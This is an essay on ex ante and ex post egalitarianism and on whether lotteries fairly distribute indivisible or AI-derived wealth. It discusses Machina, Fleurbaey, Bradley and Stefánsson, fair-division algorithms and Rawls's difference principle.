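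Some gains from AI, like the kidney, are hard to divide. Ada and Ben can each own half the shares in a company, but if they disagree about what it should do, they can't both have their way. The company may have only one chief executive and a handful of board seats, and if AI takes over most work, the few positions that still carry influence could become more valuable. Even then, a lottery is rarely the only option. People can take turns in a position or put decisions to a vote, and whoever gets control can sometimes compensate the others.

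### After the coin has landed

Suppose the judge tosses a coin for control of the company, and Ada wins. If the judge now hands over control, Ada is certain to get it and Ben has no chance, whereas a second toss would make their chances equal. Equal chances were the judge's reason for the first toss, and they seem to be just as good a reason for a second. The same reason would apply after every later toss, so if the judge kept acting on it, she would never hand over control.

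*Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (Machina, 1989) answers this with the example of a mother who has one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but would rather toss a coin than choose. When the loser asks for another toss, she can refuse because he has already had his chance.

Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, identify two assumptions behind the charge that such a person is inconsistent. The first, which decision theorists call *consequentialism*, is that a choice should depend only on what can still happen. The second is that people should rank plans in the same way as one-off choices with the same results. The mother rejects consequentialism, because she treats two situations with the same possible futures differently if the loser has had a chance in only one of them. Machina argues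 that consequentialism is a version, spread out over time, of the condition that people like her reject, so assuming it in an argument against them would beg the question. *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences (1990)* calls this reply "quite compelling".

Others, such as the economist Peter Hammond, whom Mongin and Pivato cite, think that consistency over time is a reason to accept expected utility theory. Bradley and Stefánsson note that most decision theorists expect a rational person to foresee what she will want later and plan around it. A judge who foresees that she will always want another toss knows that tossing will never settle anything, so she may as well choose a winner at once. She could also bind herself to the first result, but then she must be willing to carry out a plan she no longer prefers.

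The mother avoids this problem if she still prefers her plan after the toss. Bradley and Stefánsson argue that it can be reasonable to care about how chances are distributed for its own sake, and someone who does has a reason to remember who has already had a chance. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability (2018)* similarly argues, more generally, that if a person values some uncertain prospects in their own right, and not only for the outcomes they may lead to, her behaviour over time doesn't show that she is irrational.

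One criticism of the mother's reply is that it reintroduces Broome's fuller descriptions of outcomes. If it matters that the loser had a chance, then "he lost a fair toss" and "he never had a chance" are different outcomes, and a judge who distinguishes them need not violate expected utility theory. A second criticism is that the reply needs limits. Most people would accept it after one fair toss for one treat, but it is less clear whether they should if the loser's chance was very small, or if the draw took place years ago and settled the rest of his life.

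Another difficulty is that someone who prefers to randomise may have a reason to avoid learning the result too soon. If the judge finds out how the coin will land before she decides to use it, choosing the toss is the same as choosing the winner. Similarly, an observer who thinks Ada and Ben have even odds may consider their race fair, then change her mind when she learns that Ada's firm is almost certain to win. Ada and Ben's situation hasn't changed, but the observer can no longer tell Ben that he has an equal chance.

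If the prize is money, the judge can also divide it after the toss. Beforehand, a judge who cares only about equal expected shares is indifferent between Fair Lottery and Equal Split. Once Ada has won, the expected shares are 100 and 0, and dividing the money would make them 50 and 50. If past chances don't count, the judge should now give half of Ada's winnings to Ben, as would someone who wanted equal outcomes all along. An ex ante egalitarian who wants to let Ada keep the money therefore has to say that Ben's lost chance still counts. Experimenters have also studied this issue by letting people revise their choices after a draw.

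### What a chance is worth

Diamond's example doesn't explain why having had a chance should matter to Ben. In *Fairness and risk attitudes*, Bradley and Stefánsson (2023) examine which attitudes to risk and inequality would make a lottery better than choosing a winner. They keep the ex ante Pareto principle and compare two amounts. The first is the *certainty equivalent* of the lottery, the sure amount that would be as good for each person as taking part. The second is the *equally distributed equivalent* of giving everything to one person, the amount that the judge would consider just as good if each person had it.

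If everyone has the same attitude to risk, the lottery is better exactly when its value to each person is larger than the equal amount that the judge considers as good as the unequal outcome. Suppose the prize is $100 and two people are indifferent to risk, so each values an even chance at $50. If the judge thinks that $100 for one person and nothing for the other is only as good as $30 each, she should hold the lottery. But if people dislike risk, the lottery might be worth only $40 to each of them. If the judge also doesn't mind inequality in money, she considers the unequal outcome as good as $50 each, so she should just pick someone.

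In other words, the judge must dislike inequality more than people dislike risk. The insurance example shows how demanding this is. With square-root utilities, Ada and Ben each valued an even chance of $100 million the same as a sure $25 million. A judge who adds up their utilities gets √100 + √0 = 10 if one of them has everything, and √25 + √25 = 10 if each has $25 million. She is therefore indifferent, as Harsanyi's theorem implies. To prefer equal shares, she must care about inequality for some reason beyond the fact that extra money does less for the rich.

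Theories that allow for a stronger dislike of risk make this even harder. In *rank-dependent* theories, such as the philosopher Lara Buchak's, people adjust probabilities before using them to weigh outcomes. Suppose two patients need the same kidney and both square their probabilities. Each patient's half chance is then worth a quarter as much as the kidney, and the two chances together are worth half as much, so a judge who wanted to do the most good would avoid the lottery. A very egalitarian judge might still hold the lottery, but Bradley and Stefánsson find it ad hoc to assume that judges will be egalitarian enough. If the judge also uses a rank-dependent theory to rank arrangements for society, statewise dominance applies, and the lottery can only be as good as giving the kidney directly to one patient.

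Some psychologists and economists think that people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. On that view, the judge might hold a lottery among three patients but pay to avoid a lottery between two.

Bradley and Stefánsson prefer a theory in which chances are themselves goods with diminishing marginal value, so going from no chance to a half chance is worth more than going from a half chance to certainty. If a half chance of the kidney is worth 60% as much as the kidney itself, giving two patients a half chance each is worth 120%, and the lottery does more good than giving the kidney to either patient. A judge can prefer the lottery on these grounds without being averse to inequality, as long as she doesn't favour inequality.

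People's betting preferences provide independent evidence that extra chance has diminishing value. Many people would rather bet at known even odds than bet on the colour of a ball from an urn whose mix of colours they don't know. The first bet gives them a chance of exactly one half, while the second could give them any chance from zero to one. Diminishing value would explain this preference, because it makes the certain half chance worth more.

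This is a coherent defence of lotteries, but it has some odd implications. If a bold patient benefits more from having a chance than an anxious one, a judge who wants to do the most good may have to rig the lottery in the bold patient's favour. Bradley and Stefánsson accept this in principle, but point out that judges rarely know enough to do it and that rigging the lottery would reward people for being less cautious. They also hold that a chance is good for a person whether or not she wants it, which is hard to believe of a patient who loses a draw she never heard about.

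The theory may also recommend too many lotteries. In the running example, 50 is exactly half as good as 100. If an even chance of 100 is worth 60 to both Ada and Ben, Fair Lottery is better for both than Equal Split. Bradley and Stefánsson's argument is about goods that can't be divided, and most egalitarians would probably not want to extend it to money.

### Swapping places

Bostrom and colleagues describe two ways of reshuffling wealth that are a good test of whether an equal chance of being rich is enough. Suppose Ada has 90 and Ben has 10. In the first, a lottery weighted by present wealth, they pool everything and Ada has a 90% chance of winning it all. In the second, they draw names from an urn and have an even chance of swapping wealth.

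| Arrangement | Expected shares (Ada, Ben) | What they end up with |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 90, 10 | Ada 90, Ben 10 |
| Lottery weighted by wealth | 90, 10 | One has 100, the other nothing |
| Drawing names from an urn | 50, 50 | One has 90, the other 10 |
| Levelling | 50, 50 | 50 each |

The weighted lottery leaves expected shares as unequal as before and makes the outcome more unequal, so neither ex ante nor ex post egalitarians have a reason to want it. It is also the closest of the four to investing in AI companies, where people with more money can buy more stock.

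The two standards disagree about the urn. Someone who cares only about expected shares must consider it as good as levelling and much better than no change, while someone who cares only about outcomes must consider it no improvement. The egalitarians whom Bostrom and colleagues have in mind would not be content with it either, though a committed ex ante egalitarian could reply that they should be. Still, very few people would regard the urn as equivalent to levelling if it were all that a proposal did to help the poor.

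The urn has some appeal, since Ada can no longer count on staying rich just because she already is. It would be even more appealing if people drew again every year. Over a long life, Ada and Ben would each be rich about half the time, and their lifetime totals would usually be close. Much of the appeal of social mobility may come from this kind of repetition, which makes outcomes more equal in the long run.

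People may not get many chances at the wealth from advanced AI. Bostrom and colleagues distinguish *permutation*, in which future wealth depends less on present wealth, from *concentration*, in which wealth becomes more unequal. They think a transition to superintelligent AI could bring unusual amounts of both. Rapid change could ruin some investors and enrich others who made lucky bets, while income could shift from wages to capital, which fewer people own. But there may be less permutation afterwards, because people can bequeath capital more easily than talent, and the rich might live long enough to keep it themselves. Whoever is rich after the transition could stay rich for a very long time. In that case, an equal chance beforehand would have to justify inequality that lasts much longer than the inequality most lotteries produce.

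### Fair chances and nearly fair results

Computer scientists who study fair division have asked how far an arrangement can meet both standards when the goods are indivisible. Their usual test is *envy-freeness*, which means that nobody would prefer someone else's share to their own. If Ada and Ben toss a coin for a whole collection of assets, neither envies the other's chances before the toss, but the loser will envy the winner afterwards.

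Because some envy is unavoidable when people want the same indivisible thing, researchers often settle for *envy-freeness up to one good*. Ben may envy Ada, but his envy must disappear if we ignore some single item in her share. This prevents Ada from getting two valuable companies while Ben gets nothing. The guarantee is weak when one item matters far more than the rest. If there is only one company and Ada gets it, the arrangement passes, because without the company she has nothing for Ben to envy. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Guarantees with Fairer Endings (2025)* also discusses a stricter test, in which the envy must disappear whichever item we ignore. If Ada had the company and a desk, the arrangement would fail this test, since Ben would still envy her for the company if we ignored the desk.

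The same paper credits Haris Aziz and colleagues with the "best-of-both-worlds" approach of looking for a lottery that is fair in expectation and at least approximately fair in every possible result. *Best of Both Worlds* (Freeman, Shah and Vaish, 2020), an early version of that work, proves that there is always a lottery that is envy-free ex ante and envy-free up to one good ex post. The proof assumes that the value of a collection is the sum of the values of its items.

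The method works in rounds. Suppose the assets are a company, a data centre, some patents and an office building. Ada ranks them in that order, and Ben's ranking is the same except that he puts the patents ahead of the data centre. Both "eat" their favourite available asset at the same speed until each has eaten the equivalent of one whole asset. Each eats half the company, and then Ada eats half the data centre while Ben eats half the patents. Each half then becomes a 50% chance of receiving the whole asset, through a lottery with two equally likely outcomes. Either Ada gets the company and Ben the patents, or Ben gets the company and Ada the data centre. They then repeat the procedure with the two remaining assets.

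At every moment, Ada and Ben are each eating the asset they like best among those left, so neither would rather have the other's chances. The result can still be uneven. Ada might get the company and the data centre, while Ben gets the patents and the office building. But Ben prefers the patents to the data centre, so he wouldn't want Ada's share without the company.

In a simpler method, people draw lots for the order and then take turns choosing. This guarantees that everyone expects at least a proportional share by her own valuation, which is half the total value if there are two people. But with three or more people, one of them may still envy another's chances.

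Freeman and colleagues also prove that a strong efficiency requirement cannot always be added. An allocation is *fractionally Pareto optimal* if no other allocation, including those that split the goods, would make someone better off without making anyone worse off. Suppose Ada values a small asset at 1 and a large one at 2, while Ben values them at 1 and 3. To satisfy envy-freeness up to one good, each of them must get one asset. If Ada gets the large asset, she has 2 and Ben has 1. This is inefficient, because Ada would still have 2 with the small asset and half the large one, and Ben would have 1.5 with the other half. The only allocation that meets both requirements therefore gives Ben the large asset. That leaves nothing to decide by lottery, so Ada always gets 1, which is less than half of the 3 at which she values the two assets together.

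The same example rules out combining efficiency with ex ante envy-freeness, since anyone who receives less than a proportional share must envy somebody. Freeman and colleagues leave open whether both kinds of fairness are compatible with a weaker standard of efficiency, which compares only allocations of whole goods. They show that efficiency is possible under a looser guarantee about results, which allows Ben to envy Ada if taking one item from her share and adding another to his would end his envy.

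Money can make the problem easier to solve. Suppose Ben takes the large asset and pays Ada 0.75, in the same units as their valuations. Ada then has 1.75 and thinks Ben's share is worth 1.25, while Ben has 2.25 and thinks Ada's share is worth 1.75. Neither envies the other, and the large asset goes to the person who values it more, without a lottery. The impossibility is therefore most serious for goods such as control or status when nobody can compensate the people who go without them.

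In all these cases, people know what the goods are worth and only the allocation is random. With stakes in AI companies, people often know what they own but not what it will be worth. *Fair Division of Lotteries* (Igarashi and Oh, 2026) studies this problem with an example in which Tina, who wants tuna, and Sam, who wants salmon, must divide three fishing grounds. Two of these yield 5 tons of each fish. The third has a 1% chance of holding 1,000 tons of tuna and, independently, a 1% chance of holding 1,000 tons of salmon.

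If Tina takes both known grounds and Sam takes the unexplored one, each expects 10 tons, so neither envies the other beforehand. But there is only a 0.99% chance that neither will envy the other afterwards. If they instead take one known ground each and Sam also gets the unexplored one, Tina will envy him beforehand, but there is a 99% chance that neither will envy the other afterwards. This conflict between ex ante and ex post fairness depends on the extreme odds. Igarashi and Oh prove that when yields follow a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counting events such as fish caught in a day, any division that is envy-free ex ante also has the highest possible chance of being envy-free ex post.

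The value of a young AI company is probably more like the unexplored ground than an ordinary day's catch. But investors can divide a company's shares in a way that Tina and Sam can't divide a fishing ground. Two people with identical holdings in every company have no reason to envy each other's wealth, before or after they learn which companies succeed.

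## Judging by what each person ends up with

In Fair Lottery, Ada and Ben each have an expected share of 50, but one will get 100 and the other nothing. The case for judging ex post begins with the fact that each person lives in only one outcome and gains nothing from what she would have had in another. Her expected share reflects the judge's limited knowledge of her future, and a judge who knew the outcome would not need it.

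Both the ex ante and ex post standards are for someone who has to choose before the draw, as Adler and Sanchirico stress in *Inequality and Uncertainty* (2006). An ex ante judge compares expected shares, while an ex post judge decides how good each possible outcome would be, including how unequal it is, and then averages those judgments, weighted by probability.

### What a fully informed judge would choose

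Suppose a judge must choose between Fair Lottery and a guaranteed 40 each, and she would rather see two people with 40 than one with 100 and one with nothing. She would choose 40 each if she learned that Ada would win the lottery, and also if she learned that Ben would. Fleurbaey argues that she should therefore choose 40 each now. The only thing she doesn't know is who would win, and that doesn't matter to an impartial judge.

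This is an application of statewise dominance, and Fleurbaey uses it against people who look only at expected shares. He imagines a change in the climate that will either help people near the poles and hurt people in the tropics, or do the reverse. Either way, well-being will be distributed much worse than before. If nobody's expected well-being falls, an ex ante egalitarian has to call the change harmless, even though she knows she will call the result a catastrophe.

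In his earlier paper, Fleurbaey uses the argument against Diamond's coin toss. He imagines a device that has the winner's name written on it. If the name is Ada's, using the device is the same as giving her the prize. If it is Ben's, an impartial judge should think the result equally good. The judge's view shouldn't change if the writing is too small to read. A coin is such a device, because the way it leaves the hand determines how it will land, even while Ada and Ben each think they have an even chance.

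Fleurbaey adds that a truly random device would make no practical difference, since the judge would still be sure that one person would win and the other would lose. This argument is easier to dispute. If nothing yet determines who will win, then Ben's chance is a fact about the world, and he is right to believe in it.

The argument also has a limit that Fleurbaey accepts. If the choice is between Shared Fate and 40 each, a judge who knew that State 1 was coming would choose Shared Fate, but one who knew that State 2 was coming would choose 40 each. The actual judge can't tell what she would want with full information, so she has to weigh the odds.

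### Two children and two medicines

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012) develop the argument through a medical case in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!* Adam and Bill, two ten-year-old boys, will soon go blind unless a stranger called Teresa helps them. She can make only one of two medicines, and she must give the same one to both boys. The first leaves both considerably impaired, able to make out shapes but not to recognise a friend across the street. The second lets one boy keep excellent sight and leaves the other severely impaired, and each boy has an even chance of either outcome.

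Full sight has a utility of 1, considerable impairment 0.8 and severe impairment 0.65. The second medicine gives each boy an expected utility of ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.65 = 0.825, so the ex ante Pareto principle favours it. But Teresa is an egalitarian, so if she knew which boy would do worse, she would refuse to take 0.15 from him to give the other 0.2.

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think Teresa can't justify the second medicine by telling each boy that she weighed his chances exactly as his own guardian would have. They argue that a guardian who knew what the medicine would do would be better for the child than one who didn't. Teresa can't consult guardians who know, but she can work out what they would tell her. One would ask for the second medicine and the other for the first, and she would side with whichever boy stood to end up at 0.65. Under Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's *principle of full information*,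 if she knows that she would rightly rank two options the same way in every state, she should rank them that way now.

Teresa's dislike of inequality doesn't follow from the principle. A fully informed utilitarian would choose the second medicine every time, because its total utility is 1.65, compared with 1.6 for the other. Even a fairly egalitarian judge might agree. If she weighs utilities by their square roots, she will think 1 and 0.65 about as good as 0.816 each, which is more than the 0.8 each that the equal medicine gives. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve establish that someone who would choose the equal medicine if she knew the outcome can't consistently choose the other for its higher expected utilities when she doesn't know the outcome.

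Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve allow that fair chances may matter. If they do, Teresa should describe the outcomes more fully, as Broome does, and compare 0.8 each with a result in which one boy has 1 and the other has 0.65 but had an even chance of full sight. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve don't say whether chances matter in this way or whether lotteries only guard against favouritism. But they insist that having had a chance doesn't raise the loser's well-being.

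### Fleurbaey's criterion

An ex post judge still needs a way to weigh good outcomes in some states of the world against bad ones in others. Fleurbaey's method uses the equally distributed equivalent, which is the amount that, if everyone received it, the judge would consider as good as the actual distribution.

Take a judge who weighs well-being by its square root, so that extra well-being counts for less the more a person already has. If Ada has a and Ben has b, she averages the two square roots and then squares the result to get back to ordinary units:

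E = ((√a + √b) / 2)²

For 100 and 0, this gives ((10 + 0) / 2)² = 25, so she considers 100 for one person and nothing for the other as good as 25 each. She scores an arrangement by its *expected equally distributed equivalent*, which is the average of E across all states, weighted by their probabilities.

Fleurbaey shows that a judge has to use some version of this method if she accepts three principles. The first is statewise dominance. The second is that one certain outcome is better than another if it is better for everyone. The third is that if everyone will fare as well as everyone else whichever state occurs, she should go by their expected well-being, because such a group is like a single person taking a risk.

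The proof replaces the actual distribution in each state with its equivalent, so that 100 and 0 become 25 and 25. By dominance, this leaves the arrangement as good as it was. Everyone is now equally well off in every state, so the judge only has to compare expected values. Unlike Harsanyi's judge, she doesn't have to assume expected utility theory. The proof also doesn't determine how much she should dislike inequality. If she doesn't dislike it at all, E is the plain average and she is a utilitarian. At the other extreme, E is whatever the worst-off person has.

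### Scoring the four arrangements

The table shows how the four arrangements score under four methods, with the square root used wherever a method needs an inequality-averse function. Scores are comparable only within a column, because the two middle columns are in square roots of well-being.

| Arrangement | Average | Ex ante egalitarianism | Ex post prioritarianism | Expected equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
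| Fixed Winner | 50 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Fair Lottery | 50 | 7.07 | 5 | 25 |
| Shared Fate | 50 | 7.07 | 5 | 50 |
| Equal Split | 50 | 7.07 | 7.07 | 50 |

The average is what a utilitarian looks at, and it doesn't distinguish the arrangements at all.

The ex ante egalitarian takes the square root of each person's expected share, like the judge who agreed with Diamond, but averages the roots instead of adding them. Only Fixed Winner scores lower, because it is the only arrangement with unequal expected shares.

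*Prioritarianism* is the view that a gain in well-being matters more the worse off its recipient is. Unlike egalitarianism, it gives no weight to gaps between people. Derek Parfit, the philosopher who named it the priority view, compared the badly off to climbers at high altitude, who would find it just as hard to breathe if nobody were lower down. The ex post prioritarian takes the square root of what each person gets in each state and averages the results. Fixed Winner, Fair Lottery and Shared Fate each contain two 100s and two zeros, so they all score 5, regardless of whether the zeros fall in the same state or on the same person.

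The expected equivalent does depend on whether the two 100s fall in the same state. In Fair Lottery, each state has one 100 and one 0, which is worth 25. In Shared Fate, one state is worth 100 and the other 0, for an average of 50.

The methods differ in when the judge takes the square root. The ex ante egalitarian first averages across states, which removes the risk and any inequality that depends on the draw before she checks for inequality. The prioritarian takes the square root before averaging, so she is averse to both risk and inequality. Fleurbaey's judge takes square roots within each state and then squares the state's average, so she is averse to inequality but neutral about risk. Fleurbaey's own intuition is that Fixed Winner is worse than Fair Lottery, which is worse than Shared Fate. None of the three methods produces that ranking.

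Some people have the opposite intuition about Shared Fate, at least for losses. They would rather one person died for certain than run a risk that everyone dies together, even if the expected number of deaths is the same. Fleurbaey suspects this intuition is an illusion. A one-in-ten chance that ten people all gain $10 seems fairer than a certain $10 for one of them, and he sees no reason to judge losses differently. He makes an exception for disasters that would also prevent later generations from existing.

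### Caution on other people's behalf

The prioritarian's low score for Shared Fate is odd. Ada and Ben always end up equally well off under it, and by assumption each considers a 50% chance of 100 as good as a certain 50. Yet the prioritarian considers Equal Split much better.

Ord (2015), in *A New Counterexample to Prioritarianism*, builds a sharper case from this. In one option, a coin toss leaves two people with either 4 each or 100 each. In the other, one person is certain to have 36 and the other 49. A prioritarian who uses square roots scores the first option ½ × 2 + ½ × 10 = 6 and the second (6 + 7) / 2 = 6.5. She therefore picks the second, even though the first is perfectly equal and gives both people a higher expectation, 52 against 36 and 49. Ord shows how to construct such a case for any function that gives priority to the worse off.

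Some prioritarians reply that this should trouble them no more than any other conflict with the ex ante Pareto principle, since they never claimed to value equality. Alexandrie (2023), in *Must Prioritarians be Antiegalitarian?*, finds this reply too easy, because a utilitarian could dismiss every complaint about unequal distributions in the same way. Many people also became prioritarians because they preferred more equal distributions.

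Otsuka and Voorhoeve, in *Equality versus Priority*, trace the trouble to confusing two kinds of trade-off. They adapt a case from the philosopher Thomas Nagel in which a parent must move the family to either the city or a suburb. One child, Ann, is healthy, and the other, Ben, is about to become disabled. The city would give Ann 60 and Ben 39, and the suburb would give Ann 70 and Ben 30. Many people would choose the city for Ben's sake, although the total is one unit lower.

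Suppose instead that there is only one child, Cathy, who has an even chance of turning out like Ann or like Ben. The suburb gives her an expected utility of 50 and the city 49.5. Anyone who cared only about Cathy would choose the suburb, and nobody else has competing claims. But the prioritarian does the same sum as before, scoring the city at about 7.00 and the suburb at 6.92, and so must choose the city for Cathy too. Otsuka and Voorhoeve object that imposing a loss on Ben to benefit Ann needs a justification that taking a risk for Cathy's own benefit does not. A theory of distribution should respect both the separateness of persons and the unity of each person's life.

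Fleurbaey's criterion does treat the cases differently. For two children, it ranks the city higher, with an equivalent of about 48.9 to the suburb's 47.9. For one child, the equivalent in each state is what Cathy has, so the suburb ranks higher, by 50 to 49.5. The criterion also avoids Ord's counterexample, since the equal gamble is worth 52 and the unequal certainty about 42 (6.5²).

Alexandrie proves that this holds in general, and presents Fleurbaey's criterion as a way for prioritarians to avoid the problem. When there is no risk, the criterion ranks outcomes exactly as they do. But they would have to give up the idea that only each person's own chances matter, because the criterion ranks Fair Lottery and Shared Fate differently even though both give Ada and Ben identical chances. The philosopher David McCarthy thinks a prioritarian must, by definition, be indifferent between the two.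 Alexandrie thinks this is disputable, partly because Parfit's original lecture never mentioned risk. Whether or not they count as a prioritarian, someone who thinks Shared Fate is better than Fair Lottery cares about how one person's fate is linked to another's, which looks much like caring about equality.

### When everyone prefers the lottery

Fleurbaey's judge also faces a problem if the prize is slightly larger. Suppose the winner of the lottery gets 120 and the loser nothing. Ada and Ben each have an expected payoff of 60, which both prefer to a certain 50. But whoever wins, the equivalent is (√120 / 2)² = 30, so the judge rejects the lottery in favour of 50 each. She overrules Ada and Ben even though they agree, judge the odds correctly, and are the only people affected.

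Adler and Sanchirico show that this result extends beyond the square root. Any ex post judge who cares about equality, and whose verdicts don't change abruptly when well-being changes slightly, will sometimes reject what is better for everyone in expectation. One example is a choice between a lottery that only decides who gets which of several unequal positions and a guarantee that gives each person very slightly less than their expected well-being from the lottery. The judge prefers the guarantee because it leads to a more equal outcome, even though the lottery is better for everyone in expectation.

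Fleurbaey replies that Ada and Ben agree only because they don't know who will win. He thinks their agreement carries little weight for a reason similar to the one for discounting spurious unanimity, though it isn't spurious itself, since they share the same probabilities. Economists normally put informed preferences ahead of uninformed ones, and the judge already knows that one of the two, once informed, would want the 50. Adler and Sanchirico add that Ada and Ben are each thinking only of themselves. The judge is supposed to care about the gap between them as well, so she sometimes reaches a different conclusion.

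But the winner, once informed, would want the lottery. With full information, people who had agreed now disagree, and the judge sides with the loser only because she was already averse to inequality. Someone can think that people's agreement before the draw should limit what a judge may do for the sake of equality without being mistaken about information. The dispute is over whether the judge owes a justification to Ben as he was before the draw, with an even chance of 120, or as he is after it, with nothing.

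The certainty that someone will lose can't be decisive by itself either. Adler and Sanchirico open with the examples of cars and vaccines, which benefit most people and kill a few. Fleurbaey's criterion can accept an option even when someone is certain to lose. Suppose a million people could have 50 each, or could have 51 each except for one person, chosen at random, who gets nothing. The second option has an equivalent of almost exactly 51, so the judge accepts it. She rejects the lottery for 120 because half the people in it lose everything.

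She may also accept that lottery if the winner can compensate the loser. If every unit the winner gives up reaches the loser, they can have 60 each, which everyone prefers to 50. Adler and Sanchirico point out that real transfers usually lose something. If only a third arrives, the best the judge can do is take 30 from the winner, which leaves 90 and 10. With square roots, this raises the equivalent from 30 to 40, which is still less than 50. More than two thirds of each transfer must arrive before she prefers the lottery to 50 each. An ex ante judge would oppose any wasteful transfer, because Ada and Ben's expected shares were already equal and the waste lowers both.

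Adler and Sanchirico think the ex ante approach has worse problems than this. It requires a planner to obey the sure-thing principle when she works out what is good for each person but break it when she ranks arrangements for society. It can also make her waste resources. Suppose she scores a distribution by its total minus half the gap between two people, and tosses a coin to decide which of them gets 100 units. Ada wins, which scores 50. A second toss would use up one unit but bring expected shares back to 49.5 each, which scores 99. If the planner always compares stopping with one more toss, she will keep tossing until only 2 units are left. The mother in Machina's example would stop after the first toss, so the objection about waste applies only to a planner who looks at present expectations alone.

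Another objection is that a judge who overrules competent adults fails to respect their autonomy. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve made Adam and Bill children partly to avoid this objection, but they doubt it works for adults either, because autonomy covers the choices a person has a right to make, and the medicine belongs to Teresa. This is a good answer for someone giving away her own resources, but it would not help a judge who wanted to stop Ada and Ben from gambling with stakes they already owned.

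It also matters whom the decision-maker works for. In 2009 a US task force advised against routine mammograms for women in their forties because it judged that, for each woman, the expected harms modestly outweighed the expected benefits. Screening would still have helped some women who would otherwise die early. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve agree that a doctor shouldn't recommend a test that is bad for her patient in expectation. But they think public officials also have a duty to the women who will end up worst off, and that officials might shift money from services of modest benefit to make screening worthwhile.

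### A bystander who changes the answer

Another objection is that whether a choice makes things worse can depend on the well-being of people it does not affect. Suppose Ben is certain to get 50, and Ada is indifferent between getting 50 as well and taking an even chance of 100 or nothing. With square roots, the expected equivalent falls from 50 to about 42.7 if she gambles. If Ben had nothing, it would be 12.5 whether she gambled or not.

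One might try to correct this by adding a modest rule that a favourable risk is an improvement if some people all take that same risk and everyone else has a fixed amount that the choice doesn't change. Fleurbaey proves that this rule and statewise dominance together rule out any aversion to inequality. Three options show why.

| Option | State 1 (Ada, Ben) | State 2 (Ada, Ben) |
|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |
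| Ada gambles | 101, 50 | 1, 50 |
| Both gamble | 74, 74 | 24, 24 |

Ada expects 51 if she gambles alone, so by the rule her gambling alone is better than both playing safe. Both playing safe is better than both gambling, since each would expect only 49 if both gambled. Ada gambling alone should therefore be better than both gambling. But in each state the joint gamble gives an equal distribution and a total only 3 units lower than Ada's gamble does, so anyone with a reasonable dislike of inequality will prefer the joint gamble in both states. By dominance they must then prefer it overall, which contradicts the ranking the rule gives.

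Fleurbaey admits this is a serious challenge. The people whose well-being is most clearly fixed are the dead, and it seems strange that how well they lived should affect which risks the living may take. He replies that it may not be so strange to worry about falling below the level of our ancestors, which is close to what people mean by sustainability. In one family of his criteria, the judge weights people by rank, giving the worse off of two people, say, three quarters of the weight and the better off one quarter. She then doesn't object to Ada's gambling as long as Ada never drops below Ben. These weights give the same expected equivalents for the four arrangements as the square root does.

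The judge could also leave out the dead, but then her verdicts might change merely because some people had died in the meantime. Fleurbaey expects this to cause little trouble in practice. Still, his judge must consider unaffected people, whom the ex ante egalitarian and the ex post prioritarian can both ignore.

### Mixing the two standards

If each standard misses something, a judge might combine them. Fleurbaey reports that Ben Porath, Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed a weighted sum of an ex ante score and an ex post score. The two scores must be in the same units to be added, so the table below squares the ex ante scores. The last column shows a different kind of mixture, in which a tenth of each person's well-being depends on her expected share and the rest on what she gets.

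| Arrangement | Ex ante equivalent | Expected equivalent | Half of each | A tenth for prospects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed Winner | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Fair Lottery | 50 | 25 | 37.5 | 35.9 |
| Shared Fate | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Equal Split | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Both mixtures give the intuitive ranking that neither standard gave alone.

Fleurbaey objects that the weighted sum also combines the faults of its parts. A judge who gives half the weight to each standard scores Fair Lottery at 37.5 and so prefers it to a certain 30 each. Yet she knows that whoever wins, she would rather they had 30 each, so she violates dominance. She also scores the lottery for 120 at (60 + 30) / 2 = 45, so she chooses 50 each instead, although both people prefer the lottery. She could avoid that result by putting more than two thirds of the weight on the ex ante score. But if the prize were 101, she would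 need more than 98%, and as long as the ex post score has any weight at all, she will reject some lottery that everyone prefers.

The other mixture comes from Fleurbaey's earlier paper. If Ada and Ben live for some time before the draw, their prospects in that time may be part of how well their lives go. In Fair Lottery, the winner has 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 50 = 95 and the loser has 5, which is a little less unequal than 100 and 0. Because the judge counts prospects as part of the outcomes, she can apply Fleurbaey's criterion to these fuller outcomes without ever violating dominance over them. She still rejects the lottery for 120, which she values at about 43.

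This approach depends on prospects doing people some good. If the prize arrived in the post unannounced, the loser would never have enjoyed any hope of it. Fleurbaey suggests that the judge could count the hope people would have had if they had known about the draw, but the judge would then less clearly be measuring how well their lives went. The approach also favours holding the draw as late as possible, so that people spend more of their lives with equal prospects, an implication Fleurbaey doesn't find absurd.

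In *Priority or Equality for Possible People?*, Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey defend a related combination for choices that affect who will exist. They count both a person's final well-being and the well-being she could expect if she existed, and they would distribute the combination in an egalitarian way. This requires deciding how much weight to give expected well-being. The view becomes Fleurbaey's original criterion if expected well-being gets no weight, and ex ante egalitarianism if it gets all the weight.

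## Rawls on expectations, procedures and the worst off

The philosopher John Rawls's principles of justice apply to a society's main institutions, such as its constitution, markets and laws of property and inheritance, which he calls the *basic structure*. In *A Theory of Justice* (Rawls, 1999), first published in 1971, he writes that they do not cover someone deciding how to allot goods to people she knows, so he would not have scored Fair Lottery or Equal Split. But one of the principles, the *difference principle*, requires institutions to do as much as possible for the worst off. For AI wealth, it matters a great deal whether this means improving what the worst off can expect or what they end up with.

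### The original position

Rawls asks which principles people would agree to in the *original position*, an imaginary meeting at which they choose the basic rules of their society from behind a veil of ignorance. They know the general facts of economics and psychology, but not their own class, talents, plans or attitude to risk. Since nobody can design principles to suit their own case, Rawls thinks that whatever they agreed to would be fair.

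He argues that they would choose two principles. The first gives everyone the same basic liberties, such as the vote and freedom of conscience. The second allows social and economic inequalities only if everyone has a fair opportunity to reach the better positions and the inequalities are "to the greatest expected benefit of the least advantaged". This last condition is the difference principle. The basic liberties and fair opportunity take strict priority over it, in that order, so citizens could not trade their votes for a dividend from AI companies, however large.

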